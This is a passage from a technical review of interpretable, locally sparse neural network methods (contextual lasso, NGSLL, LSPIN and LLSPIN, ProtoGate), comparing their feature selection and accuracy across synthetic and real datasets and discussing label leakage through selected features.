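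To choose the budget, Thompson and colleagues first train a network without a limit and measure the average size of its weights. They then lower the budget to zero in equal steps, usually over 50 values, and start each network from the previous one's parameters. This saves time and gives better solutions than starting from random parameters. They use validation data to decide which budget to use.

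### Undoing the shrinkage

The budget reduces the useful weights along with the useless ones. This can help when data are scarce or noisy, but with plenty of data it makes the remaining effects look too small.

The relaxed version therefore trains a second network. It may use only the features that the first network selected for each context, but it has no budget. The final weights are a mixture:

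(1 − γ) × (weight from the first network) + γ × (weight from the second)

If the first network gives renovation a weight of 1.2 and the second gives it 1.8, a γ of 0.5 results in a weight of 1.5. Validation data determines γ, which can range from 0 to 1. Weights of zero stay at zero because both networks use the same features.

On artificial data, relaxation barely improved predictions but made feature selection more accurate, especially in large samples. This is probably because, without relaxation, the only way to reduce shrinkage is to raise the budget, which also lets irrelevant features back in.

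### Artificial data

To test whether the method finds the right features, Thompson and colleagues generated data with 10 or 50 explanatory features and two or five context features. Each explanatory feature's weight is largest at the centre of a sphere in the space of contexts and zero outside it. On average, 10% of the weights are nonzero. They used from 100 to 100,000 training rows.

With few rows, the contextual lasso predicted about as well as most of its competitors, while the same network without the projection layer sometimes did very badly. As the number of rows grew, the contextual lasso overtook the other methods in accuracy and feature selection, and eventually recovered the true nonzero weights almost exactly. The version without projection predicted nearly as well on large samples but used every feature. An ordinary deep network needed the largest samples to come close.

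These data suit the method because they come from a sparse linear model whose weights depend on known context features. When Thompson and colleagues made the true weights the same in every context, the ordinary lasso and LassoNet did better than the contextual lasso, though it still found the right features given enough data. The contextual lasso also remained competitive with 1,000 explanatory features, 990 of which never mattered, even when there were fewer rows than features.

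### Homes, household energy and news

The table compares the same methods on three real datasets. It lists each method's relative loss, which is its prediction error divided by the error of a model with only an intercept, and the average number of explanatory features it uses. A relative loss of 1 means that the features did not improve prediction.

| Method | Beijing homes: loss | Features (of 5) | Energy: loss | Features (of 25) | News: loss | Features (of 51) |
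|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.515 | 5.0 | 0.433 | 25.0 | 0.903 | 51.0 |
| Contextual model without projection | 0.505 | 5.0 | 0.387 | 25.0 | 0.906 | 51.0 |
| Lasso | 0.892 | 5.0 | 0.690 | 11.6 | 0.914 | 22.4 |
| LassoNet | 0.521 | 5.0 | 0.423 | 25.0 | 0.894 | 50.7 |
| LLSPIN | 0.729 | 4.5 | 0.639 | 24.5 | 0.923 | 51.0 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.498 | 2.9 | 0.356 | 2.8 | 0.906 | 12.6 |

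LLSPIN is a network that uses learned gates to select features for each row. The two contextual models had an advantage because someone had sorted their features into context and explanatory ones, while the other four methods received all the features together.

The energy data come from a house in Mons, Belgium. The explanatory features are the temperature and humidity in different rooms, and the local weather. The context is the month, day and hour. The contextual lasso had the lowest error while using about a ninth of the features. The limit on the weights seems to have reduced overfitting, since the same network without it had a loss of 0.387.

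Much of this accuracy may come from the date and time, though. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of nonzero weights was 0%, so at least half of the predictions in those hours used only the model's intercept, which depends on the date and time. Thompson and colleagues reasonably suggest that sensor readings matter little while nobody is active. But they don't report the error of a model that receives only the time, so the value of the remaining 2.8 features is unclear. They also split the readings at random, so the training and test data cover the same weeks, and the scores don't measure how well the model would predict a later month.

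The news task is to predict which articles on the website Mashable will get more than 1,400 shares. The context is the article's category, so the network produces only seven lists of weights, one per category, which an editor could read in full. No method predicted much better than a model with only an intercept. The benefit of the contextual lasso here is that it uses fewer features, about 13 per article compared with 22 for the lasso.

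### Voices of people with Parkinson's disease

The contextual lasso can also keep or drop features in groups. Thompson and colleagues used this to predict the progression of Parkinson's disease from 16 characteristics of patients' voices. They expanded each characteristic into five columns that together can describe a curve. Keeping only some of the five would make little sense, so the model keeps or drops all five together.

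For a group of weights, the projection subtracts a threshold from the group's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 have a length of 1, so a threshold of 0.5 reduces the length to 0.5 and the weights to 0.3 and 0.4. If the length is below the threshold, all the weights in the group become zero.

| Method | Relative loss | Voice characteristics used (of 16) |
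|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.885 | 3.1 |
| Group lasso | 0.710 | 4.2 |
| Deep network | 0.367 | 16.0 |
| LassoNet | 0.263 | 15.5 |
| Contextual group lasso | 0.113 | 1.6 |

This is the largest lead in any of the real-data experiments, but it may not reflect what the model learned about voices. The 5,875 recordings come from only 42 patients, and the random split puts recordings from the same person in both the training and the test data. The context is age and sex, which often match only one or a few people in such a small group. The network could therefore learn how advanced each patient's disease was and put that value in the intercept. The deep network also received age and sex, so this can't fully explain the difference between the two. A test on patients absent from training would show how much of the lead remains.

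The same doubt applies to the explanation. A measure of turbulent noise in speech had no effect for women of 70, a curved effect at 75 and a more negative one at 80. Thompson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the measure becomes useful with age. With 42 patients, the pattern could also reflect differences between a few individuals.

### Random starts and correlated features

If a second training run selects different features, a reader should not attach much meaning to the first selection. Thompson and colleagues therefore trained pairs of networks on the same artificial data from different random starting parameters and measured the share of features that one network used and the other did not.

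The selections differed more when there were few rows or many features. With 50 explanatory and five context features, they became almost identical by 10,000 rows. Selections from small samples sometimes looked fairly stable too, but only because both networks selected very few features. The test changes the starting parameters but not the data, so it doesn't show whether a new sample of homes or patients would lead to the same selection.

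The lasso is known to handle correlated features poorly, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness. When several features carry nearly the same information, the model may keep one and drop the rest. Temperatures in neighbouring rooms probably rise and fall together, so a zero weight on the kitchen temperature may mean only that the model used the living room temperature instead. Adding a penalty on the squared weights, as the elastic net does, would make the model more likely to keep both.

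A feature's weight may also be zero for most contexts while the feature remains in the model. To exclude the feature for every context, Thompson and colleagues suggest an L1 penalty on the network's first layer. But that layer receives only context features, so the penalty would remove those instead. Penalising the last-layer parameters that produce the feature's weight seems more direct.

### What is still unproven

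Statisticians have worked out conditions under which the ordinary lasso predicts well and selects the right features. Thompson and colleagues (2023) give no such result for the contextual lasso. They explain that existing theory for standard networks doesn't cover the projection layer, and that they knew of no guarantees for networks with similar layers. Training the contextual lasso can also end in a solution that is not the best one, whereas the localized lasso always reaches its optimum.

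In *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn (2024) go on to use a projection layer to learn a network of dependence between variables that changes with the context. They give an exact formula for the layer's gradient and a guarantee that the computation converges, though convergence does not ensure that it selects the right connections.

The closest statistical result uses decision trees instead of a neural network. *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) proves a bound on how quickly the estimated weights approach the true ones as data accumulate. The number of candidate features enters the bound only through its logarithm, so many irrelevant features do little harm. The number of context features that affect a weight matters much more. For moderately smooth weights (smoothness 1 in the theorem) and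 ignoring a logarithmic factor, 100 times as much data reduces the part of the squared-error bound that depends on this number by a factor of 10 if two context features matter, but only by about 3.7 if five do. The theorem treats each explanatory feature as relevant or irrelevant overall, so it doesn't show whether a method finds the contexts in which a weight is zero.

*Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (2026) describes a design in which one context feature determines which of several linear models applies, and proves that standard network components can represent such a model. The proof doesn't establish that training will find it. No published result seems to show when a network with a projection layer selects the right features for each context, so the evidence that its selections are correct still comes from artificial data.

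## Learned gates that select the active features

The projection layer in the contextual lasso uses one threshold for two purposes. It removes small weights, but it also shrinks the large ones. Gates separate the two decisions. One number determines whether the model uses a feature for this input, and another determines how much weight the feature gets:

w_j(x) = g_j(x) × v_j(x)

A gate g_j(x) of 1 leaves the weight v_j(x) unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes feature j from the sum.

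### Why a hard choice is difficult to train

Suppose a network computes a score for each feature and opens the feature's gate when the score is above zero. A feature with a score of 0.3, a weight of 2 and a value of 1.5 contributes 3 to the prediction. If its score changes to 0.29 or 0.31, the gate stays open and the prediction stays the same. The derivative of the error with respect to the score is zero, so gradient descent can't use it to determine whether to raise or lower the score. At a score of zero, the contribution jumps from 0 to 3 and the derivative doesn't exist. Trying every combination of gates isn't practical either, because 20 features have more than a million combinations and the best one may differ from row to row.

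Closed gates can also interfere with training. When a gate is closed for a row, it multiplies the feature's weight by zero, so the error on that row doesn't depend on the weight and can't be used to correct it. If the gate for a useful feature closes early in training, it may never reopen.

### Drawing K features at random

*Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2020) presents NGSLL, a system that lets the user set the number of active features, K. NGSLL takes each input in two forms. For text, the full form might be a sentence with its words in order, while the simplified form records only which words occur. A network called the weight generator uses the full form to compute a weight for every word in the vocabulary, and the linear model applies these weights to the simplified form. "Funny" can therefore have a positive weight in a sentence that praises a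 comedy and a negative one in a complaint about an actor. The published formula has no intercept, so the model can't make its prediction through the intercept alone, as IMN did.

NGSLL selects the K weights as follows:

1. Square the weights and apply the softmax function, which gives each feature a probability π_j. (The absolute value would also work as a measure of size, but it has no derivative at zero.)
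2. Add random noise to each log π_j. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This is called Gumbel noise, and it has the convenient property that feature j gets the highest total with probability π_j.
3. Turn the totals into soft gates by dividing them by a temperature τ and applying softmax again. At a low temperature, the winner's gate is close to 1 and the others are close to 0.
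4. Rule out the winner and draw again, until there have been K draws. Add up the gates from all the draws.

Words that don't occur in the sentence are ruled out from the start. The invented example below has four words, K = 2 and τ = 0.1.

| | funny | slow | cast | scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated weight | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability π | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| log π | −0.43 | −1.68 | −2.43 | −2.64 |
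| Noise, first draw | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gate, first draw | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Noise, second draw | (ruled out) | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Gate, second draw | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Sum of gates | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Weight after gating | 1.49 | −0.005 | 0.50 | 0.000 |

The first draw selects "funny". The second selects "cast" because of the noise, although "slow" has the larger weight. Once "funny" is removed, "slow" is selected 54% of the time and "cast" 25%. Because the noise sometimes selects a lower-ranked feature during training, the network can learn whether that feature would have predicted better.

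The draws depend on the size of the weights as well as their ranking. With only two words and weights of 3 and 0, the first word is drawn 99.99% of the time. With weights of 0.3 and 0, it is drawn only 52% of the time. The network therefore has to generate large weights to select a word consistently.

### Starved weights and coarse-to-fine training

The gated weight is g × w, so a small change in w changes the prediction only in proportion to g. With K = 1 and 49 features, 48 of the weights get almost no gradient from any one row. Yoshikawa and Iwata found that training often failed when K was very small, and they attribute the failures to these near-zero gradients.

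Their equation treats the gates as fixed. Gradients can also reach the weights through the gates, which depend on the squared weights, but a low temperature nearly blocks this route too. In the first draw above, the gate for "cast" responds to its own total at a rate of g(1 − g)/τ, which is practically zero at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the gate would be 0.045 and the rate 0.043, so training could still open the gate.

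They therefore train in two phases. In the coarse phase, K is high (10, for example) and τ is 1, so the gates are soft and most weights receive some gradient. Once the loss stops falling, the fine phase sets K to the number the user wants, lowers τ to 0.1 and continues from the same parameters with a smaller learning rate.

### Digits and sentences

Yoshikawa and Iwata tested NGSLL on images by having it classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. The weight generator received the full 28 × 28 pixel image, and the linear model received a coarse version with 49 cells. With five active cells, NGSLL was 99.5% accurate, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary deep network and 54.9% for a lasso restricted to its five largest weights.

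A simpler alternative is to train the generator without gates and keep only the K largest weights afterwards. This scored 99.1% with five or ten cells, less than half a percentage point below the version with gates. The gap was wider with a single cell (99.4% with gates and 96.7% without), though it is surprising that one coarse cell is enough to score 99.4%. Yoshikawa and Iwata don't compare NGSLL with a network that keeps only the K largest weights during training. Such a network could adapt to the restriction.

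They also tested NGSLL on three text tasks: whether a phrase is positive or negative, whether a sentence about a film is subjective, and what type of answer a question calls for. NGSLL was more accurate than linear regression with an L1 or squared penalty at every K. It matched the deep network on the subjectivity task but not on the other two. At larger values of K, the selected words often included irrelevant ones. This is a drawback of fixing K in advance, since a question with one informative word still gets K active words.

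With ten cells, NGSLL took 11 milliseconds to explain a digit, compared with 700 for SHAP and 1,110 for LIME, both applied to a random forest. NGSLL takes longer as K grows because it makes its draws one after another.

### Gates with clipped noise

Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, let the number of active features vary from row to row. Their locally sparse interpretable network (LSPIN) has a gating network that outputs a number μ_j between −1 and 1 for each feature. During training, the gate is

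g_j = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ_j + ε_j))

where ε_j is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Any value below 0 becomes exactly 0, and any value above 1 becomes exactly 1. A second network, the predictor, receives each feature multiplied by its gate. After training, LSPIN leaves out the noise.

| μ | Gate after training | Chance that the gate is open in a training step |
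|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 84% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 16% |

Because of the noise, a gate with μ = −1 still opens in about one training step in six, so its gradient is not permanently zero and training can still select the feature. The noise also discourages half-open gates. At μ = 0, the gate varies widely between 0 and 1, which gives the predictor an unreliable input, while at μ = 1 or −1 the clipping removes most of the noise. In the synthetic tests described below, fewer than 4% of the trained gates were strictly between 0 and 1.

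### Counting the open gates

To make the selection sparse, Yang and colleagues penalise the expected number of open gates. Because the noise is normal, the probability that a gate is open has an exact formula:

P(g_j > 0) = ½ − ½ erf(−(μ_j + 0.5) / (σ√2))

Here erf is the error function, which is used to compute areas under the bell curve. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities. For example, three features with μ = 1, 0 and −1 have probabilities of 0.999, 0.841 and 0.159, which add up to 2.00. Gradient descent can reduce this sum because it changes smoothly with μ, whereas the actual number of open gates changes only in whole steps.

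Unlike the L1 penalty, this one doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Raising a weight from 1 to 10 makes its L1 penalty ten times larger but leaves the expected count unchanged. LSPIN therefore doesn't need the second, relaxed network that Thompson and colleagues use to undo shrinkage.

σ determines how strongly the penalty acts at the start of training, when μ is near zero. The slope of the expected count is then 0.48 for σ = 0.5, the highest value for any σ. It is 0.19 for σ = 2 and only 0.000015 for σ = 0.1, which is too small for the penalty to close any gates.

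An optional second penalty encourages similar rows to use similar features:

λ_2 × (sum over pairs of K_ij ‖g_i − g_j‖²)

K_ij measures how similar rows i and j are (it is unrelated to the K in NGSLL). If two patients have gates (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the squared distance between them is 2, so the penalty is 1.8λ_2 if the patients' similarity is 0.9 and 0.2λ_2 if it is 0.1. The localized lasso also links similar rows, but it needs those links to find weights for a new row, while LSPIN uses them only in training.

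### One set of coefficients for every row

LSPIN's predictor is an ordinary neural network, so the gates show which features it received but not how it combined them. The linear version, LLSPIN, replaces the predictor with a linear model:

f(x) = b + sum over j of θ_j g_j(x) x_j

In LLSPIN, the weight on feature j is θ_j g_j(x), where the gate g_j(x) depends on the row and the coefficient θ_j is the same for all rows. LLSPIN can switch a feature off or reduce its weight for some rows, but unlike IMN and NGSLL, it can't make the weight positive for one row and negative for another.

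Sharing the coefficients saves data when the restriction holds. Yang and colleagues generated rows from two groups, with different relevant features in each:

- Group 1: y = −2x_1 + x_2 − 0.5x_3
- Group 2: y = −0.5x_3 + x_4 − 2x_5

The features average 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so the gating network can distinguish the groups. LLSPIN found the right features for both groups from only ten training rows, and with six it missed one feature in the second group. But x_3 has the same coefficient in both groups. When Yang and colleagues changed that coefficient to +0.5 in the second group, they had to use the nonlinear LSPIN instead. With 480 training rows, LSPIN found all the right features and had a squared error of 0.0002.

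The prediction can still depend on a feature whose gate is closed, because the gating network takes that feature as input. A feature with a zero coefficient in NIMO can likewise still affect the prediction.

### Finding the right features

Yang and colleagues measured feature selection on five artificial tasks. In the first four, the network predicts one of two classes.

- E1 has 11 features. If x_11 is negative, the class depends on whether x_1x_2 is negative. Otherwise it depends on whether x_3² + x_4² + x_5² + x_6² is below 4.
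- E2 and E3 also switch between two rules according to the sign of x_11, with other combinations of features.
- E4 has two groups of rows with different relevant pairs of features, plus 46 irrelevant features.
- E5 is a regression task. The output is x_1x_2, x_2x_3 or x_3x_4, depending on x_21, plus 2x_21. All the other features are random and equal to 1 or −1.

The F1 score compares the selected features with the true ones. It is the number of correct selections divided by the sum of that number and half the number of mistakes. Wrong selections and missed features both count as mistakes. If three features matter and a model selects two of them and one irrelevant feature, its F1 score is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

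INVASE and L2X in the table are earlier networks that select features for each row of data. L2X selects a fixed number of features, while INVASE selects or rejects each one separately. Each cell gives the F1 score, followed by the accuracy or, for E5, the squared error.

| Method | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.50; 52.0% | 0.50; 74.5% | 0.63; 71.5% | 0.13; 64.0% | 0.37; 1.019 |
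| Random forest | 0.53; 88.5% | 0.53; 88.5% | 0.63; 87.0% | 0.08; 86.0% | 0.25; 0.250 |
| INVASE | 0.54; 89.0% | 0.70; 88.0% | 0.69; 86.0% | 0.67; 94.0% | 0.15; 3.126 |
| L2X | 0.80; 88.0% | 0.61; 94.5% | 0.25; 87.0% | 0.50; 92.0% | 0.61; 0.513 |
| LLSPIN | 0.33; 80.5% | 0.72; 86.5% | 0.47; 73.5% | 0.95; 90.0% | 0.68; 0.493 |
| LSPIN | 0.98; 94.0% | 0.86; 95.0% | 0.93; 89.0% | 0.96; 98.0% | 1.00; 0.002 |

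LSPIN had the best F1 score and the best predictions on every task. REAL-X, one of the methods it was compared with, had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.85 on the first four tasks. LLSPIN did much worse on E1 and E3, whose rules involve squares and products that a linear predictor can't represent.

The lead in accuracy is less certain than the lead in F1. E1 to E3 have 200 test rows each, but E4 has only 50, so LSPIN's 98% on E4 means one error and INVASE's 94% means three. Yang and colleagues also tuned the strength of LSPIN's penalty on E4 only between 1.33 and 1.35, a range so narrow that someone must already have known it worked well.

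The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method selected the right features. On E2, L2X was almost as accurate as LSPIN (94.5% against 95.0%), but its F1 score was 0.61, compared with 0.86 for LSPIN. On E3, L2X reached 87% accuracy with an F1 score of 0.25.

Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2023) made these tasks harder in *ProtoGate* by using 200 rows instead of 2,000 and 100 features instead of 11. On their version of E1, LSPIN's F1 score fell to 0.15, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was still the highest of the ten methods, at 59.0%. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that LSPIN predicts well from the wrong features. But guessing gives 50%, and LSPIN's results varied by about nine points between runs, so the clearer conclusion is that neither its predictions nor its selections were very good with so few rows.

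Eisenberg and colleagues, one of whom co-developed LSPIN, adapted E1 to E4 for TICL³ in 2026. TICL³ has no gates and gets its zeros from an L1 penalty. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.55, even though it was given the number of features to select. The team didn't run LSPIN on the adapted tasks, so these scores are only roughly comparable with LSPIN's.

### Stability of the selection

To test the similarity penalty, Yang and colleagues treated images of handwritten digits as tables with 784 columns and tuned each method to select about ten pixels per image. They scored stability much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did for SENN, so a lower stability score is better. Diversity measures how little the selected pixels overlap between digits, and the faithfulness score uses the loss of accuracy when a pixel is removed.

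| Method | Accuracy | Median pixels | Stability | Diversity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 85.07% | 11 | 0.162 | 13.43 | 0.864 |
| L2X | 89.11% | 8 | 0.268 | 94.79 | 0.791 |
| TabNet | 96.79% | 6 | 0.265 | 89.17 | 0.759 |
| LLSPIN, no similarity penalty | 98.26% | 7 | 0.294 | 99.14 | 0.950 |
| LLSPIN, with similarity penalty | 98.18% | 6 | 0.098 | 99.05 | 0.926 |
| LSPIN, no similarity penalty | 98.45% | 7 | 0.256 | 99.84 | 0.987 |
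| LSPIN, with similarity penalty | 98.29% | 6 | 0.065 | 99.39 | 0.917 |

Without the penalty, LSPIN's selections were about as unstable as those of L2X and TabNet. The penalty improved its stability score from 0.256 to 0.065 and reduced accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. Faithfulness fell somewhat more, from 0.987 to 0.917.

INVASE was more stable than either of Yang and colleagues' models without the penalty, but its diversity was only 13.43, so it selected nearly the same pixels for every digit. Selecting identical pixels every time would be perfectly stable but would provide no information about the particular image. Eisenberg and colleagues found something similar on ten real datasets, where they trained INVASE and L2X to explain TICL³'s predictions. The two selectors scored 0.007 and 0.010 for instability, compared with 0.032 for TICL³'s own contributions. But a separate classifier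 given only the selected features matched TICL³'s predictions about half the time, compared with 89% when given the features that TICL³'s contributions ranked highest.

The similarity penalty is also based on the assumption that nearby rows should use the same features. This is reasonable for images of digits, but in a table with thousands of gene measurements, distance may be a poor measure of which patients are alike. When Jiang and colleagues tuned LSPIN on seven small biomedical datasets, it was most accurate without the penalty on all seven. Yang and colleagues used the penalty only on the digits and, in a modified form, on data about brain cells.

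The brain-cell experiment used a reversed penalty, so that dissimilar cells had to use different genes. The data contained two types of cell, each with one known marker gene. LLSPIN selected the right marker for nearly every cell, with an F1 score of 0.995, while no other method scored above 0.50. But either marker is enough to tell the two types apart, because its level is high in one and low in the other. A method that used the same marker for every cell could therefore separate the types and still score only 0.5. The preference for two markers came from the reversed penalty rather than the data.

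### Thousands of features and few rows

Removing features can improve predictions when most of them are irrelevant. Suppose 2,000 irrelevant features each get a weight of 0.02 by chance. If they are independent and standardised, they add an error with a variance of 2,000 × 0.02² = 0.8. If the gates remove all but ten of them, the variance falls to 0.004.

Yang and colleagues tested this on six datasets with far more features than training rows. BASEHOCK, RELATHE and PCMAC consist of newsgroup posts, PBMC contains data on blood cells, and COLON and TOX-171 contain gene measurements. The column for shared gates gives results for a linear model with the same kind of gates as LLSPIN, but whose gates don't vary between data rows.

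| Dataset | Training rows | Features | Ordinary network | Lasso | Shared gates | LLSPIN | LSPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASEHOCK | 379 | 4,862 | 56.5% | 74.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| RELATHE | 271 | 4,322 | 55.4% | 58.7% | 69.9% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| PCMAC | 369 | 3,289 | 54.4% | 68.1% | 85.1% | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| PBMC | 721 | 2,000 | 61.6% | 90.3% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| COLON | 49 | 2,000 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 74.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
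| TOX-171 | 136 | 5,748 | 62.6% | 87.7% | 71.1% | 92.6% | 90.3% |

LLSPIN used a median of 3 to 18 features per row and was the most accurate of all 13 methods on four of the six datasets. It beat the ordinary network on every dataset, by more than 25 points on five of them. On BASEHOCK and PCMAC, shared gates account for most of that gain, so removing irrelevant features mattered more than removing different ones for each row. Gates that varied by row added another 12 points on RELATHE and 21 on TOX-171. LLSPIN also beat the nonlinear LSPIN on every dataset, which Yang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting.

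On PBMC, LLSPIN and LSPIN typically used fewer than 20 genes, but Yang and colleagues report that the model selected more than 200 for 8.6% of the training cells. They treat this as a sign of overfitting and suggest that users watch for it. The gating network can also overfit. For PBMC it has 2,000 inputs, 500 hidden units and 2,000 outputs, so about two million parameters must be learned from 721 cells.

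### A second test of the same data

Jiang and colleagues point out that, for COLON and TOX-171, Yang and colleagues had no validation data and chose the strength of each method's penalty by the method's accuracy on the test rows. COLON has only 13 test rows in each of ten runs, so luck may explain much of the best setting's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues retested the methods with separate validation data and 25 runs per dataset.

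| Method | COLON, Yang and colleagues | COLON, Jiang and colleagues | TOX-171, Yang and colleagues | TOX-171, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.5% | 80.0% | 62.6% | 94.5% |
| Lasso | 81.5% | 79.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| LLSPIN | 83.9% | 79.4% | 92.6% | 81.7% |
| LSPIN | 71.5% | 81.3% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

Jiang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which hardly affects the comparison on TOX-171 because its four classes are almost equal in size. The ordinary network gained 32 points and went from well below LLSPIN to well above it. Across their seven datasets, the ordinary network had an average rank of 3.9 among 17 methods, the lasso 5.0, LSPIN 8.3 and LLSPIN 9.0. Gates therefore do not reliably raise accuracy even in the conditions that should suit them best, and much of their apparent benefit depends on how well researchers tune the network without gates.

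A gain is less likely when most features matter or rows are plentiful. On a vehicle dataset with 19 columns, LSPIN scored 69.0% and the ordinary network 77.9%. On a dataset of business descriptions with 857 columns and 1,080 rows, LSPIN scored 79.5% and the ordinary network 64.5%. LLSPIN also does badly when effects change in ways that its shared coefficients can't express. This may be why it predicted household energy use much worse than the contextual lasso did, while keeping nearly all the features.

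### Selecting for everyone first

Jiang and colleagues designed the ProtoGate network to avoid two weaknesses of LSPIN. LSPIN has no mechanism for finding features that matter for every row, and its predictor can learn to make up for a bad selection.

ProtoGate puts an L1 penalty on the first layer of the gating network, which removes some features from that layer for all rows. Later layers compute gates for each row, using clipped noise and a penalty on the number of open gates, as in LSPIN. They can reopen the gate for a feature that the first layer dropped. On TOX-171, balanced accuracy was 70.3% with only the L1 penalty, 87.4% with only the penalty on open gates, and 92.3% with both.

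ProtoGate has no trainable predictor. It multiplies each row by its gates, finds the most similar gated rows in the training data, usually three to five, and predicts the most common class among them. The training loss is the expected number of these neighbours that belong to the wrong class. Ordinary sorting by distance has no useful gradient, so training uses a differentiable approximation.

Jiang and colleagues argue correctly that a predictor without parameters can't adapt to a poor selection, but the gates also affect the distances between rows. If the gating network selects one pair of features for one class and a different pair for another, a row's nearest neighbours will usually share its gates and therefore its class.

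ProtoGate had the best average rank on the seven datasets, 2.0, and the highest F1 score on two of the three harder artificial tasks, though this was only 0.29. It is harder to interpret than LLSPIN because it selected between 76 and 469 features per row on average and explains its predictions with similar training cases instead of weights. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the nearest neighbours with a linear predictor, balanced accuracy fell on every dataset, by less than one percentage point on prostate cancer but from 93.6% to 66.5% on lung cancer.

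They also checked how much the row-by-row selection contributed. The strongest first-layer penalty they tried, which makes the selections more alike across rows, significantly reduced accuracy on only one of the seven datasets. This helps explain why the lasso, which selects the same features for every row, did so well on the others.

### Newer uses of gates

Several recent models deliberately share gates across inputs. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, applies the same random gates to all the patients in a training batch to learn which features matter across the population. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, use softmax to choose K features for the whole dataset, pass each through its own small network and add up the results. They prove that the number of training rows needed grows in proportion to K but only logarithmically with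 the number of available features. The proof relies on every row using the same K features, so the bound doesn't cover the extra parameters of a gating network that chooses features for each row.

Other methods keep the gates specific to each input but change what the gates depend on or what they control. In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023), a hypernetwork computes the gates from context features alone, and a shared predictor receives the gated explanatory features. With a linear predictor, this would be a version of LLSPIN in which changing a feature whose gate is closed has no effect on the prediction, as long as the context stays the same. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025) uses LSPIN's clipped gates, with the same σ of 0.5, in a system for datasets with few labels. The system includes a decision tree with a separate gating network at each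 level, so different features can be active at different depths for the same row.

In LLSPIN, a feature's coefficient stays the same whichever other gates are open. But if two features carry the same information, the best coefficient for one depends on whether the other is active. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* addresses this problem for systems that choose which features to measure for each case, up to a budget. Its hypernetwork generates a separate predictor for each set of selected features. An ensemble of these models had the best average rank on both the artificial and the real datasets. Its lead on a breast cancer dataset was largest when the budget allowed only a few features. On the Miniboone dataset, a competing method overtook it at larger budgets.

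## When the selection of features reveals the answer

The selector, the network that computes the gates, receives the whole row, so it can compute the answer and encode it in which gates are open. The prediction can then be right even if the values of the selected features contributed nothing to it.

### The smallest example

Suppose two features, x_1 and x_2, equal 5 in every row, so neither helps to tell class A from class B, though other features do. The selector opens only the gate for x_1 in rows of class A and only the gate for x_2 in rows of class B. The predictor is linear, as in LLSPIN, and its coefficients for x_1 and x_2 are 1 and −1 in every row.

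| True class | Open gate | Predictor's input | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | (5, 0) | 5, 0 | 5 |
| B | Second | (0, 5) | 0, −5 | −5 |

Every prediction is right, the contributions add up to the output, and each explanation lists one feature. But a reader would conclude that x_1 = 5 is evidence for class A, although x_1 is also 5 in class B. This is label leakage through selection, where the predictor can infer the answer from which features were selected, regardless of their values.

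Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a medical example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A selector uses all of a patient's data to predict whether the illness is pneumonia or a cold, then selects the patient's height if pneumonia is more likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but a predictor that receives only the selected one can be as accurate as a model with the full record.

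### A second channel through the weights

In LLSPIN, the answer can leak only through the gates, because the coefficients are the same for every row. A network that also generates the weights can leak the answer through them too. If only one feature x_j remains, the network can produce any output by setting w_j = output / x_j, which is the division trick applied to a single feature. Even if the same gate stayed open for every row, so that the selection revealed nothing, the weight would still encode the whole answer.

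Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) note at the end of *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a model which outputs the parameters of a linear model for each row can encode the target in those parameters. Their experiments cover only encoding through the selection of features. A test that examines only which features a network selected would miss encoding through the parameters.

### L2X and INVASE

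L2X and INVASE, two of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared with LSPIN, both train a selector network and a predictor network together to raise the probability that the predictor assigns to the right answer. L2X makes k random draws, much as NGSLL does, and multiplies the row by the resulting gates. INVASE gives each feature its own probability of selection, replaces the unselected features with a value that never occurs in the data, and adds a fixed penalty for each feature it keeps.

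Jethani and colleagues prove that this goal rewards leakage. Suppose the row fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector can then assign a different feature to each class and keep only the feature assigned to the row's class. The predictor learns which feature stands for which class, so it predicts perfectly. Keeping more features increases the penalty and can't improve the predictions, so the best solution under a per-feature penalty never keeps more than one.

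The argument also applies when the answer is uncertain. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible selections of at most two pixels, and each selection could encode a different set of class probabilities. But these results describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. On handwritten digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

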